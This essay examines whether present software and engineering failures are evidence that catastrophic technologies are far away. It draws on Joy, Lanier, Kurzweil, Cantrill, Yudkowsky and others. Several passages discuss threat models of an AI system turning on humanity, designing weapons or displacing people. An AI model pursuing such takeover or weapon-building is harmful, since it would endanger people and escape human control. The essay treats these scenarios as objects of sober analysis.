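# Whether Today's Software and Engineering Failures Show Practical Limits to Advanced Technology

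## The argument from everyday failures and the terms it needs

The argument from everyday failures is a reply to warnings that technology could destroy humanity. People who make this argument point to how badly present technology works and conclude that machines powerful enough to end civilisation will never arrive, or won't arrive for a very long time. The warnings concern catastrophic scenarios, in which a technology kills a large part of humanity or ends human control of the future.

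The most familiar example is a word processor that crashes and loses an afternoon's work. Word processors still crash, although writing documents is one of the oldest uses of the personal computer and large companies sell the software.

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, and the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team found that the most probable cause was a false signal. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, sensors registered a touchdown that had not happened. Spaceflight Now reported that nobody had programmed the flight computer to tell such a signal from a real landing, so it cut the engines about 130 feet up and the craft hit the ground at some 50 mph. One more line of code would have prevented this, according to Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000). The review team left some room for doubt because the lander sent no data on its way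 down, and nobody can confirm that it reached the final, engine-braked stage.

Another kind of failure is the bungled public project, such as a computer system, railway or weapon that a government orders and receives years late, at several times the price, or not at all. Such a project may involve no unknown science. The difficulty is often getting ministries, contractors and technicians to work together.

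If people can't manage these things, the sceptic says, they will hardly manage a machine that overruns the planet.

### The argument in premises

Writers cite different examples. Some argue from software alone, as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier did in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). The version below is a composite, so it should not be attributed to any one author.

1. A catastrophic scenario needs an integrated technology, meaning one that works only if many different parts, skills and organisations work together.
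2. An integrated technology needs high reliability everywhere, in every part and in every connection between parts.
3. Present failures show that we lack such reliability.
4. So catastrophic scenarios are impossible, or at least remote.

Simple arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, all of them must work, and each works 99% of the time, independently of the rest. The whole machine then works 0.99^100 of the time, or about 37%. With 1,000 such parts, the figure drops to roughly 0.004%. For the larger machine to work 99% of the time, each part could fail only about once in 100,000 uses. Backup parts improve these odds a good deal, but a level of reliability that seems excellent for one part can still be far too low for the whole machine.

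The third premise is weaker than it looks because its examples are a biased sample, which sceptics picked because they were failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a target that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses for aircraft, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The target doesn't show that aircraft achieve this rate, but an airliner is about as integrated as a technology gets, and its builders work to a standard that nobody applies to word processors. So at most we lack high reliability in the fields that supply the examples, and the sceptic needs to give a reason to think that dangerous technologies will resemble those fields more than they resemble aviation.

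The argument also needs something to connect its third premise, which describes the present, to its conclusion, which is about the future. Sceptics make this connection in quite different ways, some much easier to defend than others.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best, or in some of its attempts. Reliability is the share of attempts in which it does what it should under the conditions of real use. An old sports car that can reach 200 km/h but starts on only three mornings out of four has high capability and low reliability. The town bus never goes above 60 km/h but comes every day, so it suits a commuter better. The car is better for someone who needs to go very fast once and can try again the next day if it doesn't start.

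Rabanser and his co-authors, computer scientists at Princeton, treat capability and reliability as independent, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a modest one can be very reliable within its range. They also define reliability more broadly than a success rate, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Their definition covers whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with changed conditions (robustness) and can recognise when it is likely to fail (predictability), as well as how much harm its failures do (safety).

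Their measure of consistency captures differences that a success rate alone misses. They run each task several times, take the success rate p for that task, compute (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. Suppose two AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) each succeed in half of their attempts. One always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so p is 1 or 0 for every task and it scores a perfect 1. The other has an even chance on every task, so p is one half throughout and it scores 0. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does.

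The failures cited in this argument are mostly evidence about reliability. In a more recent case, one rocket launched two private Moon landers in January 2025, ispace's Resilience and Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost. Resilience crashed and Blue Ghost landed safely, according to the Associated Press's *Scientists are certain a wayward SpaceX rocket slammed into the moon* (2026). Blue Ghost's landing showed that a private company has the capability to land on the Moon. Resilience's crash is a reason to doubt that private companies can do it every time, though two flights are far too few to estimate a success rate.

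Whether unreliability protects us depends on which of the two properties a catastrophe would need. The 100-part machine above works on only 37% of attempts, but a builder who can make ten independent attempts has about a 99% chance of at least one success. A machine that unreliable is useless for an airline, but it may be enough for someone who wants to do enormous damage once. The sceptic has a stronger case where a first failure ends the project or alerts everybody else in time to stop the next attempt.

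### The scenarios in Bill Joy's essay

The sceptics of 2000 were arguing against *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. The essay warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could cause human extinction.

Joy's nanotechnology scenario starts from the "assembler", a machine that builds things molecule by molecule. The engineer Eric Drexler had described such machines and their dangers in his book *Engines of Creation*. An assembler that can build copies of itself is a replicator, and a replicator that feeds on ordinary matter could outcompete living things. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Specialists called this the gray goo problem. Joy stressed that a laboratory accident could start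 it, even if no one intended harm.

Joy took his example of an engineered epidemic from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a grieving molecular biologist releases a disease that spreads widely and kills selectively. Joy feared that genetic engineering would give people the power to cause a real plague of this kind, in war, by accident or through terrorism.

Writers have imagined machines displacing people in more than one way. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robotic industries to compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford the necessities of life. Joy also quoted a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski in which people instead hand over more and more decisions because machines make better ones, until society is too complex to run without the machines and switching them off would amount to suicide.

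In Joy's account, all three technologies can replicate themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and closely guarded information. He thought the new technologies would need no large facilities, and that small groups could use them with knowledge alone.

That last claim contradicts the first premise of the sceptical argument, and the scenarios differ in how well they fit that premise. Moravec's robots would need mines, factories and power stations that keep running without people, which requires integration on a huge scale. Making and releasing a plague also takes some integration, but once it is circulating, infected people spread it. So even if the argument works against the robots, it may not work against the disease. Joy, who spent his career trying to make software reliable, took our poor record as a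 reason for more alarm.

### Physical and practical limits

A technology can be impossible because of a physical limit or a practical one. It faces a physical limit if it would violate a law of nature, as a perpetual motion machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics. The limit is practical if the technology is physically possible but nobody can make it work.

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, distinguished physical limits from practical ones. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and directed its Palo Alto research centre, where Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle had simulated molecular machines on a computer. Brown and Paul Duguid accepted that the simulations proved such devices "theoretically feasible", but they objected that nobody had laid out, in any detail, a route from a simulation to a practical system.

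They were probably right not to argue that these technologies are physically impossible. Bacteria copy themselves, so no law of nature forbids replicators in general, though this doesn't show that Drexler's design is possible. Natural diseases already spread and kill. Human brains are physical objects, which makes it hard to argue that physics rules out a machine with human abilities. A crashed word processor can't be evidence of a physical limit either, since other programs run well on the same hardware. The argument from everyday failures therefore has to be about practical limits.

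### Limit, distance and pace

To get from present failures to future safety, the argument needs a further premise, which can take three forms. The limit claim is that the technologies needed for a catastrophe can never be made to work in practice. The distance claim is that they are possible but many decades away. The pace claim is that they may come sooner but will arrive gradually enough for society to notice and adapt.

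People easily switch between limit claims and distance claims. Joy recalled that conversations with physicists had once convinced him that nanotechnology "might not even work - or, at least, it wouldn't work anytime soon". The first half of that quotation is a limit claim and the second half is a distance claim. If the limit claim is true, we don't need to worry about gray goo, but if only the distance claim is true, our grandchildren will still have to deal with the problem.

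A limit claim needs the strongest evidence. Even a long list of failures isn't enough, because every technology that now works has a similar history. The sceptic has to identify a barrier, explain why more money, time and talent won't remove it, and show that it blocks every route to disaster. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a limit claim about AI called "technical plateau", in which scientific barriers keep AI systems from ever becoming extremely powerful. They argue that the barrier must hold for thousands of years and rule out both an AI system that turns on humanity and one that terrorists misuse. Proving superintelligence impossible would not be enough, they argue, because millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could also be dangerous if they controlled weapons and much of the economy. They also consider two popular doubts about current AI,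 that larger language models won't learn to plan and that developers will run out of human text to train them on. They think these doubts may bear more on the next few decades than on the next few millennia, which makes them support for a distance claim.

The distance claim needs evidence about both the capability gap, which is the difference between what a technology can do now and what a given scenario needs, and the speed at which that gap is closing. Everyday failures provide some evidence about the size of the gap but almost none about how fast it is closing, and both optimists and sceptics have a poor record of guessing that speed. Joy abandoned his doubts about nanotechnology in 1999, after the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. He then judged the breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within 20 years. Those years have passed and nobody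 has built one. Brown and Duguid thought useful nanotechnology was probably decades away, which has held up much better. But in the same short article they wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities or linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and they were wrong about linguistic competence. Companies now give written instructions to AI agents that modify code and manage databases.

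The pace claim depends on how fast the danger grows compared with how fast institutions respond. Joy heard a version of this claim from the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that humans would merge with robots gradually and that people would get used to it. Brown and Duguid offered historical evidence. In the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and accidents then slowed the industry drastically. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable until, within about a year, consumers boycotted it and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

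Facts in Joy's essay weaken both examples. By the time of the boycotts, US regulators had approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release, and more than half of the world's soybeans carried spliced genes, so society reacted only after the technology had spread. The nuclear slowdown was in power stations, while weapons development continued. A plan for international control of nuclear weapons went to the United Nations in June 1946 and failed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

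Everyday failures give the pace claim some support, because a product that keeps breaking in public spreads more slowly, and people have time to learn its faults. How much time they have depends on the last stage of development. In the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, the final step was large and hard. Joy warned that the breakthrough to self-replication could instead come suddenly. A long run of visible failures would not guarantee that such a technology would arrive slowly.

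## The case that present failures show a long way to go

Anyone who argues from crashed word processors has to explain why a self-copying machine or an engineered plague should be as hard to get right as a word processor. In 2000, Lanier answered that these technologies would themselves depend on software. Biotechnologists hope to control living cells in ever finer detail, and nanotechnologists hope to do the same with materials. The closer they come to handling matter as a programmer handles a computer's memory, the more their success depends on the quality of the programs.

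Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, was writing against colleagues who expected computers to become "the ultra-intelligent masters of physical matter and life", perhaps by about 2020. He thought they had confused ideal computers with real ones. The ideal computer of thought experiments carries out any instructions perfectly, while real computers are hard to improve and break down for reasons people can't always work out. A programmer can in principle make a computer do almost anything, just as a biologist can in principle write almost any change into DNA. But Lanier wrote that in practice it is "essentially impossible" to get a computer to do a complicated task reliably, without crashes or security breaches, if people also need to be able to modify the program. They can only get near this goal, and at great expense.

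### Brittle software

Lanier put much of the blame on brittleness, the tendency of software to fail completely after a small error. A program with one wrong character may not start, whereas a bridge with one loose bolt still carries traffic. In *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he compared software with DNA. A small change in an organism's genes usually makes little or no difference, which is why everybody has different genes but few people have serious birth defects. Evolution can therefore improve living things in small steps. A small change in a program too often causes a crash from which nobody learns anything.

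Brittleness also makes old software hard to replace. Once newer programs depend on an old one, any change to it may break them all, so people leave the old program, known as legacy code, alone and build on top of it. Lanier had hated the operating system Unix in the 1970s and was dismayed to see investors in 2000 put their hopes in Linux, which he regarded as Unix under a new name. He expected the problem to get worse as programs grew, because a large program contains many pieces that people wrote at different times for different purposes, and these conflict in ways that are hard to find. Programmers in a hurry make the problem worse, since it takes time and money to make a program easier for the next person to change.

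Lanier's example from Microsoft Word is about the features that guess what the user meant to type, not about crashes. He blamed a belief in artificial intelligence, which he thought made people put up with bad software because they expected it to become clever one day. That complaint is as much about taste as about engineering, and a company can correct a bad design decision if it wants to. The better evidence is that he had never met a Microsoft engineer who could turn the features off completely on his computer, although this was supposed to be possible.

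### Why faster hardware did not solve the problem

Many people in 2000 expected Moore's Law to solve these problems. Lanier described the law as a doubling of the computing speed available for a given price roughly every year and a half. He replied that in about 1990 his laptop took an hour to index all his files so that he could search their contents. Ten years later he had a far faster laptop, and the indexing took all night.

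Part of the explanation is that, with many procedures, doubling the size of a problem more than doubles the work. If a program has to compare every file with every other file, a thousand files make about 500,000 pairs and two thousand make about two million, which is four times the work. Even on a processor twice as fast, the job takes twice as long. Lanier noted that few of the most essential procedures avoid this kind of growth.

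The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. Hard disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, so the connection became a bottleneck for Lanier's indexing program, which had far more data to read. He compared the result to a traffic jam on a badly planned road.

The story proves less than it seems to, because Lanier didn't say how many more files the second laptop held. If it took ten times as long to index a hundred times as many files, it was working ten times as fast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the people whose forecasts Lanier was attacking, made a similar point in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). He invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer, and argued that programs respond slowly because users keep asking them to do more. His example was speech recognition software. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized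 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech.

Kurzweil also estimated that software developers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power available for a given price doubled about every year. He based the first figure on his forty years of writing software, so it is rough. If we accept both figures, they support half of Lanier's case, because over six years hardware would improve 64-fold and software development only twofold. Both men agreed that software lagged behind hardware, but they disagreed about whether its slow progress would be enough.

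Kurzweil thought people like Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", a phrase he borrowed from a colleague. An engineer who struggles every day with one difficult problem may fail to see how fast the whole field is moving. His example was the plan, announced in the mid-1980s, to read the entire human genome in 15 years. Biochemists who had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it thought the job would take centuries. At a constant pace it would have taken 10,000 years, but if the pace doubled every year, it would take about 14.

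This is a good warning against estimating the distance to a goal from the present rate of progress. It works best for tasks like reading a genome, where researchers repeat one operation many times and can count how much is left. Nobody can say what fraction of the work on a self-copying machine is done, so nobody knows what quantity would be doubling.

### Whether the trouble is in the nature of software

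Lanier thought that if the catastrophic scenarios were at all credible, the most important question for the future of humanity was whether software is inherently unwieldy or is unwieldy only because people make mistakes. The computer scientists Fred Brooks and David Parnas had raised much the same question in the 1980s. Lanier leaned towards the view that the problem is inherent, but claimed only "some metaphorical support" for it.

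Kurzweil replied that complex software landed aircraft and monitored patients in critical care with very few breakdowns, and that he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. If he was right about these systems, complex software does not have to be brittle. But Lanier had asked for programs that are both reliable and easy to modify, and Kurzweil did not say how easy the landing software was to change.

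Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped to do without human programmers by letting software improve itself. Lanier replied that both living things and computers have layers that change slowly and protect layers that can change fast, as an operating system protects the programs that run on it. In every example he knew, a layer that could change fast could not change very much. Germs quickly become resistant to a new drug, but they would need a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer could write an applet (a small web program) quickly, but it would look much like other quickly written applets. So Lanier did not expect a neural network (a program that learns from examples) running on Linux to grow large enough to have a flash of insight and rewrite its own operating system.

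Lanier said only that this "might be an inherent trade-off", and a few examples can't establish a law. Kurzweil objected that evolution has sped up. The first steps of life took billions of years, the main animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* emerged in hundreds of thousands. He also argued that self-organising programs, such as neural networks, can become very complex without the brittleness of handwritten rules. His model was the human brain, which has 100 trillion connections but grows from a genome that he estimated contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word.

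Contributors to Edge, the website that published Lanier's essay, also replied, and McCarty (2000) quoted two of them in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*. The historian George Dyson pointed out that hardware was the unreliable part in the early days of computing, and that the mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build reliable organisms from unreliable components. Dyson saw no difference between good code on bad hardware and bad code on good hardware. He welcomed bad code as a "primordial soup" from which more fault-tolerant, lifelike software would develop. But the two cases differ because hardware parts often fail independently, so a spare can take over, while two copies of one program contain the same mistake.

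The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in the other reply that McCarty quoted, asked whether Lanier was claiming that the dream of superintelligent machines was impossible or that we must refuse to follow the dreamers because they might succeed. Dennett thought the most coherent reading combined the two, with the dreamers wrong about what they will build, but the rest of us ending up building something else that is evil if we take them seriously.

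### A planet of helpdesks

That reading is close to what Lanier said he feared. He imagined another twenty or thirty years in which hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre. There would be so much computing that keeping it running would "consume the efforts of almost every living person". He called this "a planet of helpdesks" and joked that it would achieve the socialist dream of full employment by capitalist means.

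Lanier expected biotechnology to go the same way. Companies and laboratories were building useful databases and models, but each had its own format, and tired researchers had to carry the data from one to another. He thought a weapon like Joy's engineered plague would become cheap only if software could cheaply model and guide changes to DNA, so bad software would keep it expensive. He therefore called the most maddening features of computers "the best insurance our species has for long term survival". But bad software would also keep treatments that extend life expensive. His own nightmare was a world in which only the very rich could buy them and the rich became, in effect, a separate species.

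The protection covers only those dangers that require new and complicated software, and it may not last. Lanier wrote that computers would not become brilliant engineers if the last half century of progress in software was a guide to the next. His forecast is therefore about how far off such machines are, and it assumes that progress won't speed up. In Cato Unbound in 2006, he said that everything would change if someone found a way to get rid of brittleness. He warned readers not to believe every computer scientist who claimed to know how, because work on the problem produces many promising partial results that turn out to be useless.

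### Faults in a new computer

While Lanier drew mostly on software already in use, Bryan Cantrill, a cofounder of Oxide Computer, drew on his experience building a new machine. *Intelligence is not Enough* (Cantrill, 2023) responds to people who fear that a superintelligent AI will kill everyone. He reasoned that the AI would have to make weapons to do this, and that making weapons is engineering. He set nuclear weapons aside because serious people have worked on that danger since the beginning of the atomic age. That left new biological weapons and molecular nanotechnology. He had once read an entire book on nanotechnology before realising that nobody had built any of it.

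Oxide had designed a computer, a network switch and the software for both, down to the lowest level. Cantrill thought this was surely simpler than building either kind of weapon, yet his engineers had nearly failed several times.

In one case the main processor would not start. The engineers switched on the power in the order that the manufacturer's documents prescribed, but the processor did nothing for 1.25 seconds and then returned to the beginning of the sequence. They suspected the power supply, but it measured well, and improving it further did not help. Connecting pins that should have had no effect did not help either. After several weeks they found a bug in the voltage regulator, the component that sets the voltage for the processor. The regulator supplied the right voltage but never sent the confirmation message that the processor needed to continue. According to Cantrill's slides,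 the manufacturer's own testing tool did not check for this message.

A network card caused two more problems. At first it would not start, although every signal was within specification. The engineers found the cause by taking a working card and trying to break it. One of their resistors, at 1,000 ohms, was too weak, and they needed one of 499 ohms. The card then started, but some of its data links often failed to come up because it needed two resets instead of one. The card worked in ordinary computers because their old start-up software contained a second reset. Oxide had written its own start-up software and left the second reset out because nobody there knew that it mattered. Lanier's complaint about legacy code fits this case well.

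Cantrill thought that intelligence alone would not have found these faults, because the documentation was misleading. The breakthrough, he said, was often something that should not have worked according to everything the engineers had read, so a hyper-intelligent being would not have suggested it. He credited resilience, teamwork, rigour, optimism and curiosity. In another case, where data became corrupted at random, someone with less expertise provided the clue by noticing that certain memory addresses looked oddly similar. He argued that computer programs have no willpower or drive, so AI can be a useful tool for engineers but "cannot engineer autonomously". He considered the risk of extinction from AI negligible.

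Cantrill's examples are good support for the pace claim because they are strong evidence that engineers can't work everything out in advance. Nobody could have worked out from the manual that this particular regulator was failing to send its message. Somebody had to put the machine on a bench and try things. An AI system that designed a new weapon would run into such surprises too, and it would need time, equipment and materials to deal with them, which would give other people a chance to notice.

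The examples don't show that only humans can do this kind of experimenting. An intelligent engineer knows that manuals contain errors, and so has reason to test what they rule out. Resilience here means running another experiment after many have failed, and a program might do that without having a human character. Cantrill also described faults that his engineers fixed. Most took weeks, but they diagnosed one, a wrong component fitted at the factory, in about 80 minutes. If a surprise usually takes weeks to resolve, surprises slow a project down but may not stop it.

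### Debugging as a skill that machines may learn

Liron (2025) devoted a podcast episode, *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, to Cantrill's talk and introduced it with the words "I completely disagree". The obvious objection is that finding faults is a skill, and machines may learn it as they have learned others. Cantrill and his podcast co-host, Adam Leventhal, had more or less proposed the test themselves in *Okay, Doomer* (2023). They said that the hardware AI pessimists imagine is incredibly hard to get right, and that we should see AIs help engineers before we worry about becoming obsolete.

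Some of that help has since arrived, and part of the evidence comes from their own company, Oxide. Its published staff guidance on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, was written by Cantrill, according to Willison (2025). The guidance tells engineers not to rely on these models for debugging and describes them as useful mainly for thinking of the next question. But it also mentions that models have found faults in I2C, a simple standard for exchanging data between chips on a circuit board, from an oscilloscope screenshot. The regulator's missing message was also a failure of communication between components.

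A person still had to connect the oscilloscope and take the screenshot. Oxide also doesn't report how often models failed at the same task, so the remark is evidence that models can do it, but we can't infer how reliably.

StationLM's *Oxide and Friends*, a page of notes on Cantrill's podcast, describes another case, involving only software, in which an Oxide engineer used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, to debug crashes in a program written in a language he did not know. The program's creator confirmed that the resulting bug reports were legitimate. If the notes are accurate, the model supplied expertise that the engineer lacked, and he judged what to do with it.

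### Forecasts of centuries

*In the Year 9595*, a Scientific American article by Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, describes a failed robot demonstration at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2011. Several hundred people had met to discuss the moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours, which Kurzweil expected in 2045. Shermer had to give his talk early because the roboticist James McLurkin could not get a small swarm of robots to work. Either a wireless microphone or the room's network was interfering with their radio signals, and nobody could solve the problem. Shermer enjoyed the irony of this happening at a conference about machines surpassing people.

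The story is very weak evidence, because radio interference spoiling one demonstration in one room shows little about how the robots behaved in McLurkin's laboratory and nothing about machines in 2045. Shermer had a better reason for thinking AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence. Researchers had mapped a roundworm's entire nervous system and still could not explain how the worm "thinks", as Scientific American reported. But Shermer assumed, without defending it, that people must understand a mind before they can build a machine to match it.

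In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) similarly guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he said he would give a figure only if forced. His main reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to settle first. He also expected that a singularity, if it ever came, would bring frequent outages and terrible customer service.

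Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, replied in the comments below Aaronson's post. He argued that when nobody knows how to do something, it feels very hard, and people mistake that feeling for knowledge that it is far away. Five years before the first aeroplane, powered flight still looked fifty years off or impossible. His objection weakens any forecast of centuries based on present difficulty, but it equally weakens confident forecasts of an early arrival. Yudkowsky accepted this, as he thought people had very little ability to predict the timing either way.

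### The expectations of 2000, a quarter of a century later

Lanier was right to doubt that the upheaval would come in about 2020, and nanobots have not taken over the planet. That doesn't count against Kurzweil, who protested in 2001 that Lanier had got his dates wrong. Kurzweil expected hardware equal to the human brain for $1,000 by 2020, the software for it around 2030 and the singularity perhaps in 2040 or 2050. Lanier was also right that legacy code would keep causing trouble, as Oxide's engineers found with their network card.

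Lanier's forecast of a planet of helpdesks, where most people maintain computers for a living, has not come true so far, though his thirty years run until 2030. It looks a little more accurate if we count unpaid work, as he did in Cato Unbound when he complained about the hours users lose to updates and glitches.

Lanier's judgement of artificial intelligence has held up worst. In 2000 he called the whole enterprise "an intellectual mistake" that kept producing bad software under new names, and in 2006 he observed that no technology had reproduced human language. Oxide, whose cofounder is one of the sharpest critics of AI alarm, now has guidance that calls language models an "indisputable breakthrough" and "amazingly good at writing code". The same guidance warns that they easily "spiral into nonsense on even simple tasks", so Lanier would still have plenty to criticise.

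The argument about layers has partly failed as well. Language models are neural networks, and companies commonly run them on Linux, just as in Lanier's example. The models have not rewritten their own operating systems in a flash of insight. But StationLM also lists Cantrill himself using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to rework part of the core of the illumos operating system. A human directed that work, and it involved only one part of one system, but a program in a fast-changing layer still helped alter a slower one.

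Kurzweil came closer on the method, since he named neural networks in 2001 as a way to build complex programs without brittle rules. But he expected the main insights to come from copying the brain region by region, and engineers did not build language models that way. Lanier had qualified his doubts, writing that he saw no evidence that Moore's Law would outrun the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Language models are arguably such an achievement, and by his description nobody could have known in 2000 when it would come.

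## The case that gaps in capability close unevenly

Word processors still crash, but language models can now write documents, and nobody had to fix the crashes first to build them. People who reject the argument from everyday failures think technology usually develops this way. Each area advances at its own speed, depending on how much effort people put in and which problems turn out to be easier to solve. If they are right, the flaws in an era's worst products are weak evidence about what its most dangerous technology can do.

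Someone can accept this argument and still believe that gray goo is impossible, as long as they have a better reason than today's software failures.

### Reverse salients

The historian Thomas Hughes used the military term "reverse salient" to describe uneven progress in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 book on how electricity spread through Western societies between 1880 and 1930. Spinuzzi (2004), in reading notes on the book, explains the term as a lag in the development of part of a system. A salient is a bulge in a front line, so a reverse salient is a stretch that has fallen behind while the troops on either side moved forward.

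In early electric systems, transmission lagged behind the other parts. At the low voltage of Edison's direct current, it cost too much to send power more than a mile or so from the station. Companies were losing the customers beyond that distance, so inventors worked on the problem, and alternating current eventually solved it. Anyone who judged the future of electricity by the wires of 1885 would have badly underestimated it.

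A lag like this attracts money and talent because it holds back a system that people want. People buy a word processor despite its bugs, so the bugs may last for decades while engineers close much harder gaps elsewhere.

Hughes's idea also supports the sceptic. Better generators and lamps could not take electricity across a region until somebody fixed the wires. In the same way, an integrated technology can't arrive before its slowest essential part, however fast the other parts improve. The sceptic should therefore look for failures in parts that a catastrophe would need. Hughes also thought people could tame technology. *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2026), an American Heritage interview with him, says that apprehensive small-town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for many years, which supports the pace claim better than any crashed program does.

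### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose self-sufficient industries appear in Joy's essay, noticed another kind of unevenness, known as Moravec's paradox. In 1988 he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Science News Explores' *Easy for you, tough for a robot* gives a modern example from the engineer Ken Goldberg. A computer easily beats a grandmaster at chess, but a robot reaching for a knight may knock over a row of pawns.

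Moravec attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, and we now do both without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so it feels hard. How hard a task feels depends on human brains, so it is a poor guide to the order in which machines will acquire skills. A sceptic who says that a computer can't *even* do some simple thing assumes that machines master the tasks we find easy before the ones we find hard, which has not been the case.

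Moravec's paradox makes some catastrophes look further away than others. Moravec's own scenario needs robots that can run mines and repair factories, and machines lag at that kind of physical work. The paradox gives no reason to expect a similar delay in scenarios where a machine only has to design something or persuade people to build it.

### Experts shortly before success

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) expanded on a comment he had made about Aaronson's forecast, on how far off flight had seemed. He argued that important inventions often still look decades away five years before they appear, even to the scientists closest to them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction,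 but three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later guessed that useful nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits that he did not keep the reference.

These cases are weaker evidence of poor judgment than they seem. A forecaster who is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten, so Fermi may have judged the evidence of 1939 quite well. A reader's comment below the essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected number of remaining rolls is always 20, even just before the roll that gives the 1. Likewise, an expert who sees a 2% chance of a breakthrough every year should say "fifty years" every year, including the year it happens, so we can learn very little from hearing an expert say it.

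Yudkowsky gives two reasons why people misjudge how far away a breakthrough is. One is that its timing depends on the best-informed people, while everyone else judges by average knowledge. Sceptics who cite word processors make an extreme form of this mistake, because they judge what the leading laboratory can do by the software in an ordinary office. The other reason is that tools improve. When the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, splitting atoms meant laboriously bombarding them with particles. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a neural network result had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was about five years. He did not know the respondents' credentials, so this is only a rough guess.

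He also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers were guessing. Another reader suggested that the group with the longer estimate had first estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations, and made each date later to stay consistent. Either way, the survey is weak support for a claim about how far off such machines are, because the estimates differ by 77 years depending on how the question is worded.

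The "fire alarm" in the title relates to the claim about pace. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but only 10% responded when two actors beside them pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expected no such signal for AI that matches people's general abilities. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go and driving among the feats once proposed as signals. Machines have since managed them, but most people did not conclude that such AI was imminent. So society may have time to react and still not use it.

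### What a buggy word processor is worth as evidence

A crashed word processor may be only weak evidence that a dangerous technology is far away. Suppose, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones, that there is a 10% chance the technology is near. If it is far away, word processors are certain to be buggy. If it is near, they are still 95% likely to be buggy, because making them reliable is a separate job. Under these assumptions, seeing a buggy word processor lowers the chance that the technology is near from 10% to about 9.5%.

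Imagine 1,000 possible worlds. The technology is near in 100 of them, and 95 of those have buggy word processors. It is far away in the other 900, which all have buggy word processors. Of the 995 worlds that have buggy word processors, as ours does, the technology is near in 95, or about 9.5%. The bugs have lowered the chance that it is near from 10% by about half a percentage point.

Now suppose that a society close to such a technology would usually have mastered ordinary software too, so that only 20% of the "near" worlds have buggy word processors. Then the technology is near in 20 of the 920 worlds with buggy word processors, and the chance that it is near falls from 10% to about 2.2%. In general, if L is the likelihood of bugs when the technology is near, the new chance is 0.1L / (0.1L + 0.9).

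History suggests that L is high, whereas the sceptic's argument needs it to be low. Computer hardware was still unreliable in the early 1950s, when the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, and language models became fluent while office software still crashed. If L were about 20%, powerful technologies would have arrived mostly in periods when ordinary products worked well, and it is hard to think of examples. There are too few cases to give an exact figure, but 95% looks much closer to the truth than 20%.

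A longer list of failures helps less than one might expect. Ten buggy products, each 95% likely and independent of the others, would lower the chance from 10% to about 6.2%. But if they all have bugs for the same reason, such as customers' unwillingness to pay for better software, they are not independent, and the ten provide little more evidence than one would.

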